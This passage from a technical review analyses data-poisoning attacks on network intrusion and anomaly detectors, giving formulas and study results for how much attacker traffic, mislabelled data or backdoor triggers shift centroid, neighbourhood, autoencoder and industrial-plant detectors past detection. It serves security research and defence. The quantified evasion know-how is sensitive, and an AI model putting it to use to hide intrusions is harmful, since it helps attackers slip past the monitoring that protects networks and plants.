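where a is an arrow of length one that points from the starting centre to the malicious point. D is the distance that the centre has moved towards the malicious point, counted in radii.

A hypothetical detector looks only at the length of web requests. Its window holds 1,000 requests with an average length of 500 bytes, and its radius is 100 bytes, so it accepts lengths from 400 to 600 bytes. An intruder needs to send a malicious request of 620 bytes. That is 1.2 radii from the centre, or 0.2 radii outside the ball, so the detector will accept it once the centre reaches 520 bytes, where D = 0.2.

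### What forgetting costs

Suppose first that all the new traffic comes from the attacker. The accepted point that moves the centre furthest toward the malicious point lies on the edge of the ball in that direction. In the invented detector this is a 600-byte request, which raises the average of 1,000 requests by 0.1 bytes. The edge moves by the same amount, so the next request can be 600.1 bytes long. After 200 such requests the centre has reached 520 bytes, and the detector accepts the malicious request.

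In general, i such points move a detector with a window of n points by

D = i/n.

This is exact if each new point replaces a copy of the current average, which lets the detector store only the centre. It holds on average if each new point replaces a random old one. Kloft and Laskov argue that dropping the oldest point, as most training windows do, is no safer.

A detector that keeps every point it has ever accepted is harder to move, because each new point is a smaller part of a growing collection. The k-th attack point moves the centre by only 1/(n + k) radii, and adding up these steps gives

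D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector never discards old data, an attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move its centre by D, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph reached this encouraging result in 2006. But such a detector also can't follow legitimate changes in traffic.

The fixed window gives up more security the farther the malicious point lies from normal traffic. With 1,000 starting points and D = 3, the attacker needs 3,000 points against the fixed window and about 19,100 against the detector that keeps everything. With D = 0.2, the attacker needs 200 and 222. The exponential growth in the number of points needed protects only against attacks that look very unusual, and the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested all lay less than 0.2 radii outside the ball.

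Kloft and Laskov also examined a rule that seems more secure, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour in the window. An attacker's point should then replace a similar one and hardly move the centre. In simulations with 100 training points in two dimensions, the attack made about as little progress as against a detector that keeps everything. But the progress was still linear, and with many dimensions it was faster than i/n. They explain this with a rough estimate of the gap between neighbours, n^(−1/d) radii for n points in d dimensions. With 100 points, the gap is 0.1 radii in two dimensions and 0.95 radii in a hundred, so in high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away.

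Kloft and Laskov needed about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 real web requests. When they attacked the nearest-neighbour rule with real requests and a window of 250, the attack succeeded for all 20 exploits after replacing 2% to 35% of the window. The attack progressed about half as fast as i/n, because real requests could only approximate the ideal attack points.

### An attacker with part of the traffic

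Few attackers send all of a server's traffic, so suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, independently of the others. Here ν is the attacker's share of the points that arrive at the detector, not of the volume on a link as in the Abilene experiments.

Kloft and Laskov make several further assumptions. Ordinary points are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Their average is the starting centre, and none lies more than one radius from it. The detector accepts every ordinary point even after the centre has moved, but rejects attack points outside the current ball. The radius and window size are fixed, and each new point replaces a copy of the current average. The attacker always knows the centre's position and places each point on the edge of the ball in the direction a. Kloft and Laskov prove that this placement is the best choice at each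 step.

Let B be 1 if the next point is the attacker's and 0 if it is ordinary, and let x be the position of an ordinary point along a, in radii from the starting centre. Then one step changes the displacement as follows:

D_{i+1} = D_i + (1/n) × [B(D_i + 1) + (1 − B)x − D_i].

If the point is the attacker's, the bracket equals 1 and the centre advances by 1/n. If the point is ordinary, the bracket equals x − D_i. Since x averages zero, ordinary points pull the centre back by D_i/n on average. This pull strengthens as the centre moves away, while the attacker's push stays the same. Taking averages over both kinds of point gives

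E(D_{i+1}) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) × E(D_i) + ν/n,

and, starting from D = 0,

E(D_i) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν).

The factor in square brackets starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it, so the expected displacement stays below ν/(1 − ν) however long the attack lasts. At that value the forward and backward shifts balance on average, because a fraction ν of points push forward by 1/n and the remaining fraction 1 − ν pull back by D/n.

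An attacker who controls 5% of the points can shift the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. The limit is 0.176 radii at 15% and a full radius at 50%. In the invented detector, these limits put the longest acceptable request at about 605, 618 and 700 bytes, so 15% is not enough to get the 620-byte request accepted. The limit, ν/(1 − ν), equals the number of attack points per ordinary point, so an attacker who sends 18 requests for every 100 ordinary ones can shift the centre by at most 0.18 radii on average.

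The window size n doesn't affect how far the attack can eventually go, but a longer window slows it in proportion. An attacker who controls 5% of the points covers about 61% of the possible distance after one window's worth of traffic and 94% after three.

This limit applies to the average, and in any single run the centre fluctuates around it. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance, which matters for small windows. With ν = 5% and a window of 1,000 points, the standard deviation in a long attack could be as high as 0.024 radii, almost half the limit, so the attacker can be expected to get somewhat further than the average now and then. With 100,000 points it is at most 0.0024. Their simulation used a window of 100,000 points scattered over a disc, and the centre followed the predicted curve closely.

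### The critical share

The attacker succeeds if the centre can move far enough to bring the malicious point inside the ball. Turning the limit around gives the smallest share that allows this on average:

ν = D/(1 + D).

Here D is the distance from the malicious point to the edge of the ball, in radii. Kloft and Laskov calculated this critical share for real exploits. They recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a German research institute and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 exploits from a security-testing toolkit. The detector described each request by its three-byte sequences, learned from 1,000 normal requests, and used a radius that flagged 0.1% of them.

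The exploit closest to normal traffic lay 0.058 radii outside the ball and had a critical share of 5.5%. The farthest lay 0.179 radii outside and had a critical share of 15.2%. Five of the 20 exploits needed less than 10%, and the other fifteen needed between 13.2% and 15.2%. The 2010 preprint by Kloft and Laskov reports the same figures as the journal version. Both versions give the range as 5 to 20%, which is wider than the 5.5% to 15.2% in their results.

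The formula was tested by simulating attackers who controlled different shares of the training points. For the farthest exploit, it predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the points, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. For the closest, it predicted 5.5%, and the attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. The tests covered only two exploits, but the close agreement suggests that the simplifying assumptions caused little error on this data.

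Kloft and Laskov think that such shares would be a serious obstacle on highly visible sites, where matching even a tenth of the traffic takes a lot of resources. The obstacle is much smaller on a quiet site. The institute received about 14,500 requests a day, so the farthest exploit would have needed roughly 2,600 attack requests a day, fewer than two a minute, and the closest about 840. On a site with a million requests a day, the same two exploits would need about 179,000 and 58,000.

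The critical share also depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Suppose the operator widens the radius by 10% to reduce them. The farthest exploit, at 1.179 old radii from the centre, is then 1.072 new radii away, and its critical share falls from 15.2% to 6.7%. The five closest exploits would lie inside the ball or just outside it, so the intruder would need little or no poisoning for them. As with evasion, the attacker benefits whenever the detector has to accept more varied traffic.

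The result also depends on the assumption that normal traffic never changes. If the average of ordinary requests itself drifts by m radii towards the malicious point, the same recursion gives a limit of m + ν/(1 − ν). A drift of 0.1 radii would reduce the critical share for the farthest exploit from 15.2% to 7.3%. The drift could just as easily go the other way and help the defender. Ten days of traffic from one institute can't show how large the drift is over a year, but the Czech measurements suggest that it is often substantial.

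### Stopping when false alarms rise

The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the detector accepts every ordinary point. Once the centre of the hypothetical detector has moved from 500 to 520 bytes, the detector accepts only requests of 420 to 620 bytes. It flags ordinary requests of 400 to 420 bytes and no longer learns from them, which had pulled the centre back most strongly. As the detector rejects more ordinary requests, the attacker supplies a growing fraction of the points it learns from, and the centre moves faster.

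Kloft and Laskov therefore add a guard. The operator tracks the false-positive rate, and if it exceeds a limit α, the detector discards what it has learned and returns to a safe earlier state. In the preprint it also stops learning for a while. With the guard, the expected displacement stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this limit is the same as the earlier one. When α = 0.5%, an attacker who sends 5% of the points can move the centre by at most 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The formula then rules out success on average if the attacker sends less than 14.8% of the points for the farthest exploit, down from 15.2%, or less than 5.0% for the closest, down from 5.5%. The proof also assumes that ordinary points spread equally far on both sides of the centre along the direction of the attack.

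They chose the 0.5% limit by experiment. They ran poisoning attacks for 10,000 steps each, varying the attacker's share of the training data, and measured how many of 500 held-out normal requests the shifted detector flagged. They judged 0.5% high enough not to interrupt learning in normal operation. But each of the 500 requests counts for 0.2%, so the choice rests on a difference of two or three requests.

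The guard requires an estimate of the false-positive rate. Kloft and Laskov propose holding back new training data until there is enough for a reliable estimate, for example for 24 hours. They don't explain how the operator would separate false alarms from real ones. Because attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the total alarm rate could probably substitute for the false-positive rate.

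That substitute would create a new weakness. An attacker could send large amounts of harmless but strange traffic to push the alarm rate over the limit and stop the detector from learning whenever they liked. The detector would then become outdated, as the forecasting model that Koumar and colleagues trained only once did. Kloft and Laskov do not analyze attacks that aim to cause false alarms, so the guard's protection against slow poisoning is little evidence that it would withstand this attack.

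### Detectors that judge a neighbourhood

The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) exists because every ordinary point helps to hold the centre in place. Some anomaly detectors instead treat a point as normal if enough other points are near it, and ordinary traffic elsewhere in the feature space doesn't affect that decision. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) studied how many poisoned points an attacker needs against two detectors of this kind and a third that learns a boundary around normal data.

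DBSCAN, a clustering method, counts the points within a fixed distance ε of each point. If the count reaches a minimum, the area is dense, and overlapping dense areas join into a cluster. Whatever lies outside the clusters is an anomaly. An attacker can make an anomaly look normal by filling the gap between it and the nearest cluster. For a gap of length g and a minimum count of k, Bhargava's estimate of the number of points needed is

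k × g/(2ε), with the fraction g/(2ε) rounded up.

With k = 30, ε = 0.4 and a gap of 1.2, the attacker needs 60 points. An attacker who knows the training data may need fewer, because ordinary points already in the gap count towards the minimum.

This formula doesn't include the size of the training set. Sixty points are 8.6% of a training set of 700, but 0.006% of a window of one million flows. In Bhargava's experiments, mostly with 700 normal points, the attacker needed 6% of the training data on average. That average applies only to training sets of that size and a minimum count of 30.

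The second method, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it can find anomalies beside a tight cluster even when other clusters are loose. Bhargava set the number of neighbours to 20. In the worst case, 20 poisoned points close to the anomaly are enough, whatever the size of the training set, because they become all of its nearest neighbours. In the experiments, the attacker needed 7.6 points on average, or 1.4% of the training data.

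The third detector, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary that leaves at most a set fraction of its training data outside. An attacker can use up this allowance by adding points stranger than the malicious one, which forces the boundary to expand until the malicious point falls inside. The attacker needs to add at most the allowance multiplied by the size of the training set. With an allowance of 2% and 700 training points, that is 14 points.

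Bhargava's more efficient method needed on average 0.76% of the training data, and a simpler one without optimisation needed 1.22%. The share needed rose with the allowance. An operator who lowers the allowance to reduce false alarms therefore also reduces the share an attacker needs, as widening the radius does for the centroid detector.

These attacks would also evade a defense that watches for a rise in false positives. Moving the ball of a centroid detector leaves ordinary points outside it on the far side, but expanding a cluster or boundary takes in more ordinary points along with the malicious one. In most of Bhargava's tests, the false-positive rate fell or stayed the same during the attack. For one kind of network scan, poisoning DBSCAN cut the rate from 1.7% to 0.3%, which would look to an operator like an improvement.

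Bhargava's figures come from easier conditions for the attacker than Kloft and Laskov's. The poisoned points go straight into the training set, whereas the centroid detector doesn't learn from anything it flags. The simpler attack on the one-class SVM uses points that the detector itself flags, so an operator who removed flagged points before retraining would probably stop it. The poison consists of feature values, and nobody checked whether real traffic could produce them. The network data included KDD Cup '99, a benchmark that was already twenty years old. The low counts show that very few points can be enough to poison neighbourhood methods, but they don't show what an intruder would need on a live network.

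### Why no share is safe for every detector

An attacker who controls 0.1% of a training window of one million flows has 1,000 flows. Under Kloft and Laskov's assumptions, this is enough to move a centroid detector by about 0.001 radii, far less than even the closest exploit they tested requires. Against LOF with 20 neighbours, it is fifty times as many points as the worst case requires. None of these studies tested a window this large, and an operator would probably use more neighbours for one, but LOF would need more than 1,000 neighbours before the worst case required more points than the attacker has.

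For the centroid detector, the share of training data an attacker can safely be allowed to control depends on the particular attack. To tolerate an attacker with 5% of the requests, an operator would have to know that every important attack lies at least 0.053 radii from the edge of the ball, plus some margin for fluctuations and drift. Nobody can know this about attacks that haven't appeared yet, and some will lie just outside the ball, where almost any share is enough for the attacker to succeed.

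The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) also doesn't apply to attackers who add traffic to links, as in the Abilene experiments. Deep detectors lack the simple geometry that made the centroid calculation possible, so the evidence about them comes mainly from experiments that add attack data to the training set and measure how much detection worsens.

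## How fast do deep-learning detectors degrade as attack data enter their training sets?

Kloft and Laskov could calculate a critical share for the centroid detector because every training point shifts the same average. A deep network has thousands or millions of weights instead of a single average, so researchers train it repeatedly with increasing amounts of attack data in the supposedly benign traffic and measure how much detection worsens. Most studies insert unmodified recorded attacks, so their results describe contamination. A few, mainly of industrial plants, test data designed to mislead the detector.

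### Why an autoencoder learns to rebuild attacks

Many of these experiments use autoencoders, which compress and rebuild each flow and do this badly for flows unlike their training data. A flow with 80 features might have to pass through a layer that holds only ten numbers. Benign flows survive this fairly well because their features follow regular patterns. Byte counts rise with packet counts, for instance, so the network can work out one from the other. The anomaly score is the squared length of the difference between the flow x and the rebuilt version x̂:

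score(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of these scores over the whole training set. Suppose the set holds 990 benign flows with an average score of 0.01 and 10 flood flows with an average score of 4. The floods make up 1% of the flows but contribute 40 of the total score of 49.9, so the quickest way to reduce the total is to rebuild floods better. If the network has capacity to spare, the floods' average score might fall to 0.02, and later floods would pass as normal with a threshold of 0.05.

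Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) also write in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that autoencoders have so much capacity that they readily memorise the attacks in a contaminated training set. Simpler models are also vulnerable. An autoencoder with only linear layers, trained on squared error, finds the same normal subspace as PCA, and the Abilene attacker distorted that subspace by adding variance.

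### Six models and three datasets

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) compared six deep anomaly detectors in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained each one on half of a dataset's benign records plus 0, 5, 8 or 12% attack records, and repeated every combination 20 times with new random splits. They measured detection with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the fraction of attacks caught). The autoencoder trained on clean data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a collection of 16 million flows from a simulated network, had a precision of 69.5% and a recall of 57.6%, for an F1 of 63.0%. The table shows the average F1, in per cent, at 0% and 12% contamination.

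| Model | What its anomaly score measures | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | How thinly the training data cover the area around the input | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding error | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
| NeuTraLAD | How poorly learned variations of the input match it | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |
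| ALAD | Rebuilding error inside a generative network | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| DUAD | Rebuilding error, after repeatedly dropping the most scattered training data | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| DSEBM | A learned "energy", low for inputs like the training data | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |

DAGMM degrades most steeply on KDDCUP, but that result deserves the least weight. About 80% of KDDCUP records are attacks, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make the "attack" class the minority. The "attacks" in that column are therefore normal traffic. DAGMM's results also varied widely between runs, with a mean F1 of 76.3% and a standard deviation of 20.9 points at 5% contamination, so a single run could have made it look either robust or ineffective.

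On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the autoencoder lost about two points of F1 for each percentage point of contamination up to 5%, where it scored 53.1%. Its F1 then fell to 45.3% at 8% contamination and 42.0% at 12%. NeuTraLAD fell faster, from 61.7% to 49.1% at 5% contamination and 30.0% at 8%. Nkashama and colleagues attribute the poor results on this dataset, even for DUAD, to attacks that overlap with normal traffic. DUAD can discard contaminated data only if they look different from the rest.

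The autoencoder's row seems to combine two versions of the model. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues, 2024) reports the row's KDDCUP figures for a plain autoencoder. It reports the row's CSE-CIC-IDS2018 figures, a fall from 63.0% to 42.0%, for a version with an added constraint that pulls the compressed data towards a learned centre. The plain autoencoder fell from 60.2% to 23.4% on that dataset, a loss of about 37 points instead of 21. DUAD's steady score on NSL-KDD also seems to depend on that constraint, because without it DUAD dropped from 92.6% to 78.7%.

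### A flat line can belong to a poor detector

DSEBM lost only 1.1 points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, by far the smallest loss in that column, but its F1 on clean data was only 32.9%. A program that flagged every flow would score about the same on one of the splits that Nkashama and colleagues describe. The test set in that split holds the other half of the benign flows and 60% of the attacks, so about 20% of its flows are attacks. Flagging every flow would therefore give a precision of about 20% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 33%.

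On KDDCUP, DSEBM's recall stayed near 99% at every level of contamination, but its precision fell from 94.1% to 86.7% because it raised more false alarms. An operator who raised the threshold to reduce those false alarms would miss more attacks.

F1 also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise on a real network, where attacks are much rarer than one flow in five. With the same split, the autoencoder's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 6% of benign flows when trained on clean data and about 13% at 12% contamination. On the network with a million flows a day, the clean detector would raise about 62,000 false alarms a day, too many for it to be usable at that setting. At 12% contamination, false alarms would rise to about 134,000 a day, while the fraction of attacks caught fell from 58% to 42%.

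These scores also depend on labels that an operator wouldn't have. For each trained model, Nkashama and colleagues used 20% of the labelled test set to find the threshold with the best F1, then measured F1 on the rest. An operator without labels usually sets the threshold from the training data, for example at the anomaly score that 99% of training flows stay below. If 5% of those flows are attacks with high scores, the threshold falls among the attacks' scores. Contamination can therefore degrade detection more in practice than these experiments show, because it distorts the threshold as well as the model.

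### One per cent of one kind of attack

The averages combine many kinds of attack in both the training and test data. Nkashama and colleagues also contaminated the autoencoder's training set with one kind of attack at a time, at a rate of only 1%. F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fell from 63% to 57% with distributed floods, to 53% with botnet traffic and to 50% with ordinary floods. The botnet result matters most because the detector then missed the botnet completely, while a security team watching only the overall score would have seen a ten-point drop.

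At 5% mixed contamination, with attacks chosen at random, the autoencoder recognised less of the benign traffic but caught more infiltration and SQL injection attacks than before, though still few. This is probably because the new threshold was in effect stricter.

Attack data that make up 1% of the training set can do so much harm when they come from a single botnet because the flows resemble one another. The detector has to learn only one additional pattern to reconstruct them all, whereas a mixture of attacks contains many patterns that compete for its capacity. This favors intruders, who need only their own kind of attack to pass. In a training window of a million flows, 1% is 10,000 flows, which a single infected machine could produce in a day of scanning.

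### Infected devices in the training data

Training data can become contaminated at these levels without a deliberate attack. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, point out that operators collect training traffic from routers in working networks, where some devices may already carry malware. According to a 2023 Nokia report they cite, about 0.1% of connected devices are infected each month, and 2% in residential networks.

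A small share of devices can produce a much larger share of flows. Suppose a network has 1,000 devices, and 999 of them open 1,000 connections a day each. The other is infected and opens 50,000 a day as it scans the internet. It makes up 0.1% of the devices but produces almost 5% of the training flows.

Kamiguchi and Nishio tested Deep SVDD, a neural relative of the centroid detector. Its network maps each flow to a point, and training pulls the points towards a centre. The detector flags flows that land far from the centre as anomalies. Kloft and Laskov's limit doesn't protect this detector, because it applies to an attacker who has to move the centre through a fixed feature space. In Deep SVDD, the centre can stay fixed while the network learns to map the attacks onto it.

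With 10% attack flows in the training set, Deep SVDD's F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.925 on ToN_IoT and from 0.831 to 0.797 on NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several collections. On flows from IDS2018, the collection Nkashama and colleagues used, it fell from 0.876 to 0.590. With the same model and share of contamination, the loss depended heavily on the traffic. These are again scores at the best possible threshold.

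Nkashama and colleagues (2024) found similar losses on recent traffic from networks of connected devices. On CIC-IoT23, which covers 105 devices, NeuTraLAD scored highest on clean data, at 85.2%, but lost more than 30% at 12% contamination. No model reached 70% on Kitsune, a collection of attacks on a camera network, even with clean training data.

### Steering a detector that keeps retraining

In the experiments so far, the attack data go straight into the training set. An attacker has a harder time influencing a detector already in service, because the operator may retrain it only on data that raised no alarm. The most detailed tests of this case are on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. Detectors for these systems often read sensor values instead of network flows.

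A typical attack falsifies a sensor's readings. If the level sensor on a full water tank reads low, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. An autoencoder trained on normal operation may detect the attack because the false level doesn't match the flow through the pipes. The detector in these studies compares each reading with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and raises an alarm only if the largest gap across all sensors stays above a threshold for a run of consecutive readings.

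*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of this detector and can falsify the sensor readings that both the controller and the detector receive. The attacker poisons the detector gradually, as in the boiling frog attacks on PCA. In tests on SWaT, a dataset from a small water treatment plant in Singapore, the detector resisted all ten relevant attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors might be harder to poison than image or malware classifiers.

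The next version of the study reversed that finding. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated seven SWaT attacks against detectors that read sequences of four different lengths. The simpler of their two poisoning methods, which moves step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack, succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases. The other, which follows gradients through the training process, succeeded in 20. The earlier failure was weak evidence that the detectors were robust, just as a failed evasion attack would be.

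On SWaT, the simpler method needed between one and 39 poisoning sequences. On artificial signals, where the training set was as long as ten sequences, some successful attacks needed 85. Such an attacker has to supply far more data than the operator originally trained on, and falsify a sensor for a long time without a technician noticing or the plant changing.

The detector's settings made a large difference. One attack lowered a tank's reported level by a millimetre a second, and at the default threshold one or two sequences were enough to hide it. With the threshold halved, both methods failed unless the detector read only the shortest sequences. On SWaT, the researchers could lower the threshold to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms, but that depends on how regular a water plant is, and few networks with human users would be regular enough to allow it.

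Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, then tested attackers without full knowledge of the detector. Some poison still worked when the detector used a different training procedure, but it failed in all 70 settings tested when the defender used another type of neural network. The poison reduced the second network's error on the attack by about as much as it reduced the first network's, but this was not enough to bring the second network's error below the detection threshold.

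They also attacked a simulated chemical plant, which, unlike a recorded dataset, reacts to what its sensors report. The controllers' responses to the poison could set off the detector or shut the plant down early, so the attacker first had to train models to predict them. Four to eleven poisoning sequences then hid three of the four attacks completely. For the fourth, alarms dropped from 349 to 71, and the remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to help. Most real attackers would not have a simulator of the plant to practise on.

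### Contaminated records from the same plant

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used SWaT to train eleven detectors on normal readings contaminated with recorded attack readings, as might happen if someone mislabels an archive. The attack readings numbered between 1% and 10% of the clean ones, so the 10% level is about 9.1% of the final training set. The researchers chose each threshold with clean, labelled data.

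The detectors that did best on clean data were mostly those hurt most by contamination. When randomly chosen attack readings made up 1% of the training data, the F1 of an autoencoder that reads sequences fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. LOF, which Bhargava poisoned with a handful of points, fell from 0.876 to about 0.398. A nearest-neighbour detector and one that compares angles between neighbouring points lost even more. An autoencoder that judges one reading at a time declined gradually, from 0.867 to 0.566 at 10% contamination. PCA started lower, at 0.813, and never lost more than 0.045.

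The collapse of the neighbourhood methods is probably exaggerated. SWaT has one reading per second, and Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random for these detectors, so a contaminating reading can come from the same attack as a test reading, one second earlier. A nearest-neighbour detector then has a near copy of the test case in its training set. This is a fair test against an intruder who repeats an attack already in the archive, but not against one who tries a new attack.

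### What contamination can and can't show

PCA was stable in this study, but in the Abilene experiments poisoning made it miss many more floods. The two studies used different data and measures, and they also contaminated the training data differently. Ozbek and colleagues inserted recorded attacks that were never meant to distort a model, whereas the Abilene attacker put all of the added variance where it would help hide a later flood. A detector that tolerates the first kind of contamination can still fail against the second. Experiments with recorded attacks therefore show roughly what an unnoticed infection would do, but they give only a minimum for the damage that a deliberate attacker could cause with the same share of the training data.

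Ozbek and colleagues also inserted the attack readings closest to the average of normal operation, but this test is not equivalent to an optimised attack. At low contamination levels, these readings often did less harm than randomly chosen ones, because a reading can be close to the overall average without being close to the particular attack that the intruder wants to hide.

The curves above can also overstate what a new intruder could achieve against a detector that is already running. Contamination experiments add attacks to the training set without checking whether the current detector would have flagged them. If the operator removes flagged data before retraining, a good detector will keep out many of the obvious attacks. The curves fit the first training set better, since no earlier detector has filtered it. An intruder who is already in the network when the operator collects that data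 doesn't have to proceed gradually.

The studies of deliberate poisoning include the filter, but they provide little evidence of how quickly detection declines as the attacker's share of the training data grows. Kravchik and colleagues tested whether poisoning could hide one chosen attack, counted the sequences needed, and gave the attacker full knowledge in most tests. Their detectors also monitored a few closely related sensors, while a network detector may process dozens of features from thousands of unrelated users. In the closest network study they cite, Madani and Vlajic gradually added existing malicious samples to an autoencoder's training data rather than designing new ones. The evidence on network autoencoders is therefore mostly about contamination, and the damage from optimised poison at a share of 1% or less remains largely unmeasured.

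## What changes when the attacker plants hidden triggers or joins shared training?

The contamination experiments varied how much attack traffic entered an unlabelled training set. A supervised classifier also learns from labels, so an attacker can harm it by corrupting some of them. An attacker can also hide a pattern in a few training flows, or join a group of organisations that train one detector together. Depending on the attack, the attacker's share is measured as a fraction of the labels, training points or participants.

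### Who decides that a flow is malicious?

Nobody can label a million flows a day by hand. *LMDG* (2025), a system that generates data on attackers moving between machines inside a network, lists three common alternatives. Researchers who stage their own attacks can label records by the time each attack ran. Others compare records with profiles of known behaviour or use the verdicts of existing security tools. *ESAFE* (2021), which searches a company's logs for intrusions, began with known signatures and rules of thumb. It reports that normal traffic was also hard to label because ordinary networks are so noisy.

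Security analysts also create labels whenever they close an alert as genuine or harmless. *Talkin’ SMAC* (2021), a blog post by the security company Rapid7, warns that time-saving decisions can spoil these data. It is hard to say how often that happens. Braun, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2023), in *Understanding the Process of Data Labeling in Cybersecurity*, found no earlier work on labelling from the practitioners' point of view. According to *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023), most of the burden of labelling a dataset falls on whoever creates it. The people who later train or run a detector may not have helped label the data, so they have little chance to notice errors.

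An attacker can corrupt labels without access to them. If an operator labels as benign everything that the signature rules let through, any attack that evades the rules enters the training data with the wrong label.

### How many labels have to be wrong?

Suppose a training window of one million flows contains 50,000 nearly identical flood flows, and an attacker gets 30% of them labelled benign. A flexible classifier will learn to give such flows a score of about 0.7, so with an alarm threshold of 0.5 it still catches the floods. To get them through, the attacker has to mislabel more than half of them, or over 2.5% of the window. If the operator has raised the threshold to 0.8 to limit false alarms, the floods start to pass once about 20% of them are mislabelled.

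Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, found that accuracy fell similarly slowly at first for a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017. The forest classified 99.8% of flows correctly with 20% of its training labels reversed, 97.7% with 40% reversed, and 84.3% with 60% reversed. The last figure is surprisingly high, because a forest trained on mostly wrong labels should do worse than guessing. It would make sense if the researchers had reversed only the labels of attacks. Attacks make up about a fifth of the dataset, so a detector that missed nearly all of them could still score about 80%.

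*Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021) reports that a support vector machine's scores fell overall as the share of flipped labels rose to 50%, but its accuracy increased when that share went from 20% to 25%.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) measured how many training labels an attacker must change before a neural network lets one kind of attack through every time. On traffic from a small industrial system and from household devices, this ranged from 15% to 80% of all labels. An attacker who only relabels attacks as benign can reach 80% only if attacks make up at least that much of the data. In a real training window, perhaps one flow in 10,000 is malicious, so relabelling every attack would change 0.01% of the labels. These benchmark percentages are therefore of little use for judging real networks unless they are restated as a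 fraction of the attack's own labels.

Errors in one rare class are also hard to see in overall accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives a bound: if a class makes up a fraction β of the data, misclassifying all of it lowers overall accuracy by at most β. Its experiment used a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. Trucks were about 3% of the training data, and relabelling 48 of them as cars, 0.5% of the total data, made the classifier mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Relabelling about a sixth of the trucks was enough, presumably because the classifier had few trucks to learn from and they resemble cars. Similarly, if a botnet accounts for 0.1% of test flows, a detector could miss all of it and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

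### A pattern that the test set doesn't contain

A backdoor is even harder to find by testing. Ordinary traffic hardly ever contains the planted pattern, so the detector behaves normally on any test set the operator is likely to have.

The invented flood shows why this takes so little data. To make the detector pass all floods, the attacker had to outweigh the correct labels on 50,000 similar flows. Suppose the attacker instead wants to pass only floods with a pattern that appears in at most ten of those flows. If the attacker adds fifty floods with that pattern and the label "benign", they outnumber the correctly labeled ones by at least five to one. Those fifty make up 0.005% of the window, 1/500 of the 2.5% needed before. The other floods keep their correct labels, so the detector still catches them and its accuracy doesn't suffer.

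Backdoors can work with very little poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by altering feature values in a few training records. For password-guessing attacks, the backdoor worked 28% of the time with 0.001% of the training data poisoned, 79% with 0.002% and 100% with 0.005%. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%. If the network trained on 80% of the dataset's 16 million flows, 0.005% is about 640 flows. According to the abstract, 0.001% is enough for high success rates, which overstates the password-guessing result, although some other backdoors in the study did better at very low shares.

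Spelter and colleagues changed numbers in a table, but the attacker in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) faces more realistic limits. This attacker can add connections but can't change or remove existing ones, and has no control over labels. The poisoned points are benign traffic with extra connections mixed in, so this is a clean-label attack. Such an attack needs more poisoned data, because the classifier can already identify those points as benign from their other features and so learns to rely less on the trigger.

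The main test used botnet traffic from a university network. Each training point summarised half a minute of one machine's connections to one port. With 0.1% of the points poisoned, up to 70% of malicious points that carried the trigger pattern evaded a classifier built from decision trees, and with 1% poisoned, 95% did. F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.037 on average. The attack was less effective against a neural network. Success varied a good deal between runs, partly because the trigger patterns differed in size.

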